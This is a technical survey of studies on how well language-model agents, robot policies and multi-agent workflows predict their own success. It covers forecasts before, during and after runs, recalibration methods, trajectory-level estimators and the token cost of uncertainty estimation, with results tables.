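*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, extends P(IK), the probability of knowing an answer, to the probability of completing a task. It uses 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changing 107 lines in four files on average. One run can take about 15 minutes.

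For each of three models, one agent attempted the repairs and separate agents built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The forecasting agent could read the program's files and history but not change or run anything. It could still plan the repair in its reasoning, so making the forecast may have involved part of the work of the repair. The agent that judged the finished repair saw the changed files but no test results. In a variant, this judging agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

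| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
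| Brier score, before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score, after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always giving the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every average estimate is far above the true success rate, and every Brier score is worse than that of a constant estimate. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, agents gave 62% of failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful repairs less than a 30% chance. Gemini's forecasts were all so close to 100% that they were almost useless for ranking repairs.

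For all three models, forecasts made before the run ranked the outcomes slightly better than estimates made after it, but the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real. The 95% intervals before and after the run are 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. If timing made no difference, forecasts would do better in all three of three independent comparisons one time in eight, and these comparisons are not independent because they use the same 100 tasks.

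Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from the task's difficulty. Whatever the cause, the run did not noticeably improve the estimate. The second objection, that a self-estimate requires running the system, therefore matters less here than it would if the later estimates were good.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. For 87% of the tasks, all three models gave forecasts on the same side of 50%, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

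### Asking for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs reduced overestimation for every model. In one case, an unsuccessful repair to the Open Library website added a field to the list that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

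Lowering the estimates helps to identify failures only if the reduction is larger for failed repairs than for successful ones. The bug search lowered Claude's average estimate by 16 points on failed repairs and 8 points on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5 points. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and p = 0.18 for Gemini). GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate fell by 12 and 11 points, so the search didn't help to identify its failures.

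The search cost $0.52 per instance, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review, because the agent took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7. For Claude and Gemini, the extra steps may have added some information. A user of GPT-5.2-Codex could have got the same benefit as the search by subtracting about 12 points from every estimate.

### Confidence during a run

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents judge unfinished attempts after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC:

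| Share of the run completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT-5.2-Codex runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell in both successful and failed runs. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in runs that later succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. Stopping every Claude run with an estimate below 50% at the last checkpoint would have ended at least two thirds of all Claude runs, including many that were going to succeed. Once the repair was finished, Claude's average estimate had risen back to 61%. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates became better at distinguishing successes from failures during the run, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

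The checkpoints themselves would be difficult to use in practice, because nobody knows when a run is 75% complete until it has ended.

Barkan and colleagues found that confidence often moved in the opposite direction. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, up to 70 calls. They told the models that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates rather than on the repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models nevertheless became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

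The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking outcomes, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. They then got worse, because their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models ranked outcomes significantly better after submitting their repair than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, even though they were allowed to reason in this experiment.

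The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite trends. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the working agent gave its own estimates. Kaddour and colleagues instead had a separate agent read the record of the work and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. The experiments also used different models. An owner therefore needs to check how a particular system behaves before treating falling confidence as a warning or rising confidence as reassurance.

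### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Systematic overestimation is the easier fault to correct. Platt scaling adjusts every estimate with an S-shaped curve whose two constants are fitted to past results. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. The 0.01 probably overstates how well the correction would work on new tasks. With 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about 4 percentage points from its expected value, so such a low ECE suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks.

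Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.58. The corrected estimates would mostly be close to 35% and would be little help in predicting which repairs will work.

The contract game, where a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1, gives a dollar value for each improvement. An owner who believed the original estimates and accepted all 100 tasks would lose $30, from 35 successes and 65 failures. With recalibrated estimates, the owner would decline nearly everything and break even. With perfect discrimination, the owner would accept only the 35 tasks that succeed and earn $35.

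GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.62, which makes them of limited use to an owner. Suppose the estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and 35% of all tasks succeed. The half of the tasks with the higher estimates would then have a success rate of about 43%, and the other half about 27%. This would help someone choose which tasks to try first, but attempting even the better half would lose money in the contract game.

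Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can correct their bias from experience. They offered each model nine contracts in a row and kept the earlier tasks, decisions and results in the prompt. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not improve. It already ranked the tasks better than chance, and it benefited from that ranking once it accepted fewer of them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn about nothing. All the models continued to predict success rates above 50%, despite the failures they had seen. Their decisions were otherwise sensible, since they consistently accepted contracts above some level of confidence and were somewhat averse to risk. The poor results therefore came mainly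 from the estimates.

The contracts tested knowledge of task difficulty more than self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They left out tasks that only some of the models had solved, where a model would need to know something about its own abilities to predict its success.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after prompting agents for their confidence in three ways. The estimates always exceeded the success rates, so the paper recommends them for ranking, but not as probabilities unless they are recalibrated. It suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. This could explain overconfidence during a run, but not the high forecasts made before any action.

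### Results for models from 2026

Both experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) repeated the forecasts with GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters. In each task, an agent typed commands into a terminal to do a job such as configuring a server. The paper used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 100 from an easier set, TBLite.

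Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone. Suvarna and colleagues compared the average estimate with the results of 32 attempts at the same task. This is a better test than a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails and so can't show whether the model had a chance of, say, 60%.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate, TBLite (points) | 13 | 22 | 38 |
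| Overestimate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (points) | 15 | 24 | 41 |
| Brier score, TBLite | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score after subtracting the average overestimate | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of always giving the success rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Subtracting the average overestimate from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that overestimate (0.13², or about 0.02, for GLM-5.2). After this correction, all three models score about the same as a constant estimate. A recalibration that also narrowed the spread of the forecasts might do better. Suvarna and colleagues did not report AUROCs, which would show directly how well the forecasts ranked the tasks.

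Two of their examples show a success and a failure of self-knowledge. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The identical forecasts would make sense if the models were judging how hard the task looked rather than whether they could do it.

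Estimates made after the run contained some useful information. Suvarna and colleagues gave models the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and selected the attempt each model rated highest. A random choice would have succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect one 85.0%. The success rate was 54.2% using Qwen3.5-9B's ratings of its own attempts and 64.6% using GLM-5.2's ratings. The records included the output of the agent's commands, which may have revealed errors. A weak signal is also much more useful for choosing the best of 32 attempts than for judging a single attempt.

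*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports less encouraging results for newer models that had to accept or reject work. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished best between correct and wrong work, but it still accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and 92.2% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but no more accurate, accepting 40.4% of the wrong work and 41.6% of the correct work. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, which is 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra. These values are close to the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews by older models.

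Models may judge their own work differently from that of other models. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of repairs, so a preference for their own work cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

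Agents' forecasts of how long they will take have a similar weakness. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to predict their running time before they rebuilt a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gave roughly the same forecast for every task. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. According to the fitted trend, when a task took Opus 4.8 ten times as long, its forecast was only 1.7 times as long. Its average forecast was therefore close to its average running time largely by coincidence, much as a constant estimate can happen to equal the success rate.

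### Training on the outcomes of whole tasks

Recalibration cannot improve the ranking, so better discrimination requires changing the agent or the information it has. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to attach a confidence to each action, and rewards it for confidence that matches the final outcome of the attempt. The tasks come from simulated environments for household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

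Training the model on recorded attempts raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 on chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 on adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping. These figures pool the steps of all attempts, and part of the gain reflects how far along an attempt is. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After controlling for step number and output length, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

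Another experiment trained the agent while it did the household chores. Over the first three steps, where position in the run has little influence, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Training only the format of the answers raised it by 0.02. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded at the tasks as often as before. Each version had only one training run, so the differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

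The trained agent's estimates at its first step, before it had received any response to its actions, identified which tasks it was likely to fail. Its estimates were much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An owner deciding whether to assign a task needs to know only whether the agent is likely to fail it, but deciding whether to stop a run also depends on knowing whether that attempt is a good one.

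## Experiments on token and action signals during a multi-step run

A fifty-step agent run can produce thousands of token probabilities. Using them to predict whether the agent will succeed at the task requires combining them into one number.

### Four ways to combine the steps

The usual procedure is to average the tokens within each step and then combine the steps. Suppose a run has four steps with confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.98:

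| Combination | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.98 | The final step reflects anything that went wrong earlier |
| Average | 0.87 | All steps matter equally, and strong steps make up for weak ones |
| Minimum | 0.60 | The weakest step decides the outcome |
| Product | 0.53 | Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did |

If the agent misread the request at the second step, the last step may still have high confidence, because it follows from the misreading. In a long run, the average of the step confidences hides one weak step, just as an average over tokens hides one weak token in a long text. The product of the step confidences falls with every step, even if the agent does nothing wrong. Neither the product nor the minimum can rise when the agent repairs a mistake.

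### An agent that serves customers

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the average on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and uses tools such as an order database. The 114 retail tasks include returning goods and changing orders, and the 114 telecom tasks include repairing a phone's data connection. The agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, and Kimi-K2.5 also played the customer. Each agent attempted each task once.

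Oh and colleagues compared three signals, each averaged over the agent's turns: the log probabilities of its tokens, the entropy over the five most likely tokens, and a stated probability that the current response or action was correct. All three therefore concern single steps. The table gives the AUROC of each average for success at the whole task:

| Agent and tasks | Success rate | Log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
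|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Correlations with success were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks. With 114 tasks and about as many successes as failures, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so even 0.597 could be due to chance. The AUROC in the last row is less precise because Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks, which raises the standard error to about 0.15.

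Oh and colleagues plotted the average uncertainty of successful and failed runs from start to finish. The two groups overlapped throughout, and the signals did not become clearer as the runs went on. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Once an agent has settled on the wrong diagnosis of a phone fault, its uncertainty about what to write next may be low.

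### What users and tools contribute

Part of the difficulty is that the agent writes only half of the conversation. If U stands for uncertainty, measured as entropy, Oh and colleagues write the total for a run as

U(run) = U(request) + Σ_t [U(action at step t) + U(response at step t)]

The probabilities of the agent's output tokens give only the action terms. They do not include, for example, the chance that the return period for a customer's lamp has expired, or that the customer will then ask for something else.

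The agent's model could fill the gap by computing the probabilities of incoming messages. Oh and colleagues were able to check this because their customer was a language model whose actual token probabilities were available. The agent's estimates for the customer's messages differed markedly from the actual values. In many cases, a separate model prompted to act as an observer and predict the next message came closer. Human customers may be harder to predict, since people write differently from language models. Even perfect predictions of the messages would not show whether the agent will succeed, because a surprising message can help the agent as easily as hinder it.

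Interaction can also reduce uncertainty, which none of the four combinations accounts for. If the customer ordered two lamps, the agent should ask which one to return. There are many ways to phrase that question, so its tokens may have low probabilities, but the answer removes the ambiguity. Oh and colleagues sketch a method that lowers the uncertainty estimate by the amount of information gained when an agent gathers information through a well-grounded action, and raises it for other actions. The method requires a classifier for the actions and an estimate of how much each response reveals about the request, which is notoriously hard to obtain.

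To learn to make better step-level estimates, systems would also need data on whether each step was right. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every turn as right or wrong.

### Calibration at each step

A task can be miscalibrated even when each step is calibrated, but the proof of this doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. Lin and colleagues measured them with an agent that answered 300 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from more than one article. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B, could search for an article or give its final answer, and had at most six steps. At every step it stated its confidence in the current action and, separately, its estimated chance of getting the final answer right. It succeeded on 66% of the questions.

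The 300 runs contained 954 steps, and Lin and colleagues treated each step as a checkpoint at which a user might want an estimate. They compared the agent's figures with a baseline that used only the step number and the success rate of other runs that had reached that step.

| Estimate | ECE, all steps together | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of final success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
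| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

The product of the step confidences ranked the checkpoints better than the step number did, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The stated chance of success had no clear advantage over the step number. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the stated chance and the product both had significantly worse Brier scores than the step number, by about 0.05. Across their experiments, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used no information about the question, the agent's work or the search results.

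The ECE of 0.125 also hides a large change during the run. At the first step, the agent's average estimate was 17 percentage points below the success rate. At the sixth, it was 32 points above. Adding these gaps to the success rates gives the estimates themselves:

| Step | Runs still going | Average stated chance | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% |

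The agent's average estimate was nearly the same at both steps, but the group of runs had changed. Most successful runs had finished after three steps, and most runs still going at the sixth step were failing. The agent did not lower its estimate nearly enough to reflect this.

Recalibration with a single correction curve, fitted to all steps together, reduced the ECE to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the gaps shrank only at the early steps and stayed essentially unchanged at the late ones. The late errors had little effect on the ECE because there were far more early checkpoints than late ones. A user who relied on the corrected figures to decide whether to stop a long run would still be badly misled.

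Lin and colleagues also tested a predictor that used each run's final length, which isn't known while the agent is working. Its AUROC was 0.645, higher than that of any estimate in the table, because runs of three steps succeeded 77% of the time and runs that reached the limit succeeded only 13% of the time. An experiment on finished runs can therefore make a signal look useful when it mostly reflects how long each run lasted.

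Lin and colleagues measured how step errors are correlated in chains of separate questions and in ALFWorld, a household simulation where two models had up to 50 steps per task. In the chains, they found a small positive correlation in one of four conditions, where the model's reasoning on earlier questions stayed in view. The confidence interval barely excluded zero, and they did not correct for testing four conditions. In ALFWorld, success at a step correlated positively with success at all the earlier steps for both models, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the success rate over every stretch longer than a few steps, as the formula for dependent steps predicts. The stronger dependence in ALFWorld makes sense because an agent that goes to the wrong room is still there when it takes its next action.

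### Action tokens in robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as one to put a pot on a stove, and produces a robot's next movements. Two such models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, write the movements as tokens, which software converts into motor commands. Each movement therefore has a probability, just as a word does.

*SAFE* (2025) compares these probabilities with a detector, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. Researchers train the detector on complete runs labeled as successes or failures, and they do not need to mark when a run went wrong. One version scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Another version, an LSTM (a network with a running memory), reads the activations in order.

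The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks. The detector learned from seven of them and faced the other three without further training. These are the AUROCs for failure on the unseen tasks, averaged over three random divisions of the tasks:

| Signal | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, maximum | 0.538 | 0.694 |
| Token probability, average | 0.516 | 0.580 |
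| Token entropy, maximum | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Token entropy, average | 0.500 | 0.586 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| Distance to activations from earlier runs | 0.695 | 0.846 |
| SAFE detector, adding up scores | 0.735 | 0.804 |
| SAFE detector, with memory | 0.725 | 0.845 |

For OpenVLA, the token measures were close to chance. For π0-FAST, they contained some information, but the activations contained much more. The SAFE detector's use of activations mattered more than its design, since simply measuring the distance to activations from earlier runs worked as well as SAFE for π0-FAST.

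The results for the token measures also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For π0-FAST, maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.63 on the unseen tasks and 0.47 on the seen ones. This measure requires no training, so it should not matter whether a task was seen. The gap of 0.16 must come from which tasks and runs fell into each group, so differences of a few hundredths between the token measures mean little.

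One likely reason for the weak results is that, as with words, a high probability may only mean that the next movement fits the previous ones. A robot that has dropped the pot may continue the motion of placing it on the stove.

The SAFE detector raises an alarm when a run's score crosses a threshold, which changes over the course of the run. SAFE sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs, so that a chosen share of them, say 90%, would stay below it from start to finish. If new runs resemble the old ones, at most about 10% of successful runs will trigger a false alarm. This guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector catches, and it can fail on unfamiliar tasks, because the threshold is based on runs of familiar ones.

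### Several agents in one workflow

In the insurance system that Custers and Aslansefat built, four agents prepare the data, model the risk of claims, review the work and explain the result. The system calibrates the agents' log probabilities before a Bayesian network combines them, but calibration cannot add information that the log probabilities lack.

A test with faulty data shows how little they contained about one type of failure. Custers and Aslansefat ran the workflow on 20 datasets into which they had introduced errors, such as missing values or a shift in the population. The table compares these runs with ten runs per model on the original data:

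| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success, original data | 0.735 | 0.551 | 0.601 |
| Estimated success, faulty data | 0.734 | 0.557 | 0.583 |
| Increase in prediction error | 20% | 21% | 17% |
| Faulty datasets that the agents noticed | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The estimates hardly changed when the data was faulty, although the resulting insurance models became considerably less accurate. The agents could write equally fluent code and reports for good and bad data. With Qwen2.5, the reviewing process detected 90% of the faulty datasets, so the agents' reports contained a warning about problems that the combined probability did not reflect.

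Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked, affected the estimates much more. The network's estimated chance of success was 87% with a temperature of 0.2 for all agents and 59% with the default of 0.7. These are estimates rather than observed success rates, so they do not show that the workflow became less reliable by that amount.

The network's estimate is also close to the product of the agents' average confidences. With Llama 2, the four agents averaged 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.88, which multiply to 0.67, while the network's estimate was 0.73. For the other two models, the product was also within 0.1 of the network's estimate. Adding stages would therefore lower the estimate even if each one worked well.

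### Estimators trained on whole runs

Averages and products discard most of the record. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, keep more of it with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC):

1. Record the log probabilities of all the tokens the agent writes during a run.
2. Summarise them in 48 features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it is at the first and last steps, and how many steps and tokens the run has.
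3. Fit a logistic regression to runs that someone has marked as successes or failures. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

A reduced version drops features that contribute little. The method can learn from small samples. With 100 to 400 marked runs on one set of factual questions, it had a lower average error than five more complex methods, and its results varied much less between tests.

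Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks, for which the agent wrote short programs to search the web or do calculations. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers, and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. The table gives results for factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), using the reduced version of HTC:

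| Estimate | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: Brier | GPQA: AUROC | GPQA: Brier | HLE: AUROC | HLE: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.593 | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.531 |
| Last step | 0.699 | 0.186 | 0.614 | 0.413 | 0.604 | 0.561 |
| Average over the run | 0.692 | 0.193 | 0.649 | 0.402 | 0.551 | 0.560 |
| HTC | 0.752 | 0.140 | 0.706 | 0.213 | 0.644 | 0.090 |

HTC ranked the runs better than the best simple combination on each of the three sets, by 0.04 to 0.06. Token probabilities from a multi-step run therefore contain information about success that averaging them or using only the last step leaves out.

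The Brier scores exaggerate the improvement on HLE. A score of 0.090 with an AUROC of only 0.644 suggests that the agent succeeded about one time in ten, since at that success rate a constant estimate of 10% would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. HTC probably improved the score mainly by learning that the agent usually fails. Temperature scaling reduced the Brier score of the last-step measure only from 0.561 to 0.278. It can move confidences towards or away from one half but not across it, so it cannot turn a typical confidence of 0.8 into 0.1. Platt scaling, which also fits a constant term, would have been a fairer comparison.

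The general agent benchmark GAIA is closer to the tasks people give agents, with planning, several tools and real websites. On its 165 tasks, HTC had an AUROC of 0.686 when trained on other GAIA runs, compared with 0.607 for the last step. A version trained only on the other seven sets had an AUROC of 0.647, but it was slightly better calibrated than the version trained on GAIA, with an ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142.

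Moving a trained estimator to new tasks did not always work so well:

| Training set → test set | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on test set's tasks | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on test set's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |

Moving from one set of factual questions to another made neither the ranking nor the percentages worse. Moving from exam questions (MMLU-Pro) to HLE left the ranking as good as before, but the percentages were wrong by about 50 points on average. A user could correct much of that error with even a few marked results from the new tasks. Moving from factual questions to graduate science made the ranking worse as well, which recalibration cannot fix.

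Run length could explain part of HTC's success, because its features include the total number of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested each group of features separately, including the group with the step and token counts, and found that no single group was enough, so length alone doesn't account for the results. The features describe the complete run, so they include information that an observer would not have halfway through.

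### Detecting a failure and anticipating one

Zhou and colleagues' objection concerns predicting success before the task starts, and none of these signals exists until the agent takes its first action. HTC needs at least one step to compute a feature. Zhang and colleagues scored it on finished runs, though they argue that the same features could be applied to unfinished ones. They found that the most important single feature on a set of tasks most often described the first or last step. If the first step alone were informative, a user could let the agent take that step and then decide whether to continue, which would be close to a forecast. However, their published scores do not separate the first step from the rest of the run.

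The experiment by Lin and colleagues has a similar gap. Their AUROCs pool all the checkpoints, so an estimate can score well by predicting failure at late steps, which belong to failing runs. Before any task begins, all tasks are at the same step, so a baseline that uses only the step number gives them all the same estimate and cannot help anyone choose among them.

The robot experiments illustrate why an early warning may be impossible for some failures. In one run that *SAFE* describes, the activations looked normal at first and moved into the region typical of failures when the robot dropped the pot. The detector responded only after the drop had begun. The activations at the start may have been no different from those in a run where the robot kept its grip.

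Detection during a run is still useful if someone can act on it. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as

advantage = expected value if one intervenes now − expected value if the agent continues

Suppose success is worth $10 and a person can always finish the job for $4, so intervening is worth $6. Two agents each have a 30% chance of failure. One is editing a copy of a program, where a failure costs $1, so letting it continue is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = $6.70. The other is carrying a pot that would cost $20 to replace, so letting it continue is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1. The person should therefore take over only from the second agent, although both are equally likely to fail. A warning that comes after the agent has dropped the pot is too late to save the $20.

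## Measurements of what a self-estimate costs per instance

The objection that a system must run on every instance before it can estimate its own success is an objection about cost, and for a language model one can calculate that cost. Commercial providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, so

cost per instance = prompt tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

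Suppose there are 10,000 instances, each with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an output of 5,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. At illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the prompt costs $0.004 and the output $0.10, for a total of $0.104 per run. Different ways of getting an estimate then cost very different amounts:

| What the model does on each instance | Cost for 10,000 instances |
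|---|---|
| Reads the prompt | $40 |
| Reads the prompt and states a confidence in 10 tokens | $42 |
| Reads the prompt, reasons briefly and states a confidence, in 256 tokens | $91 |
| Completes one run | $1,040 |
| Completes one run, then rereads everything to check its answer | $1,280 |
| Completes ten runs | $10,400 |

The table has no separate row for the answer's log probabilities because the model computes them during the run. If the provider charged for each prompt only once, the price of the ten runs would fall only slightly, to $10,040, because the output makes up 96% of the price of a run.

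That share depends on the task. If the output were a single letter in a short template, say five tokens, a run would cost $0.0041, nearly all of it for reading the prompt. An estimate made before the run would then save almost nothing. The cost objection is therefore weak for multiple-choice questions and much stronger for tasks with long outputs.

Agents cost more because they usually reread the growing record of their work at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each of n steps adds k tokens to the record, the agent reads

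nP + k · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 50 steps that each add 1,000, this comes to 1,325,000 tokens, or $5.30. If the agent itself writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens at each step, its output adds only $0.20. A run of 100 steps would cost $21.00, almost four times as much as the $5.50 for 50 steps. Providers may charge less for text that their software has recently processed, which would reduce these figures considerably. Without such a discount, the 50-step run costs almost 700 times as much as reading the first prompt.

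### Semantic entropy

The methods that sample several answers are the most expensive, and semantic entropy is the best known of them. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 article in the journal *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often ten.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
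3. Each group gets a probability. The simplest choice is its share of the samples. An alternative is to add up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in the group, then divide by the total for all groups.
4. The semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups, so different wordings of one answer don't count as uncertainty.

The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of samples. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) counted the tokens that different methods used with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text, semantic entropy used an average of 195.9 tokens, compared with 19.4 for one answer. On questions about patients' medical records, it used 430.2, compared with 43.3.

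Using fewer samples makes the estimate less precise. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, the share of that answer among ten samples has a standard error of 0.13. Halving the error takes 40 samples. The number of comparisons between answers grows faster than the number of samples, since ten answers form 45 pairs and 40 answers form 780. Software can skip many of these comparisons by checking each new answer against one member of each group of matching answers.

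Researchers often use a separate, eleventh run to generate the answer they will grade. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, choosing the answer from the groups of samples separates right answers from wrong ones better, so the extra run is unnecessary. The paper also reports that fitting the sampling temperature to a set of questions with known answers improved both calibration and discrimination. The temperature needs fitting only once, so this adds nothing to the cost per instance.

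### What the extra samples gain

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, compared semantic entropy with the total log probability of a single answer, using four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure of success is the prediction rejection ratio. It is 1 if removing the answers with the highest uncertainty removes the worst answers first, and 0 if it does no better than removing answers at random. These are averages over the four models:

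| Questions | Typical answer length (tokens) | Log probability of one answer | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 4 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| SQuAD | 18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| BabiQA | 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

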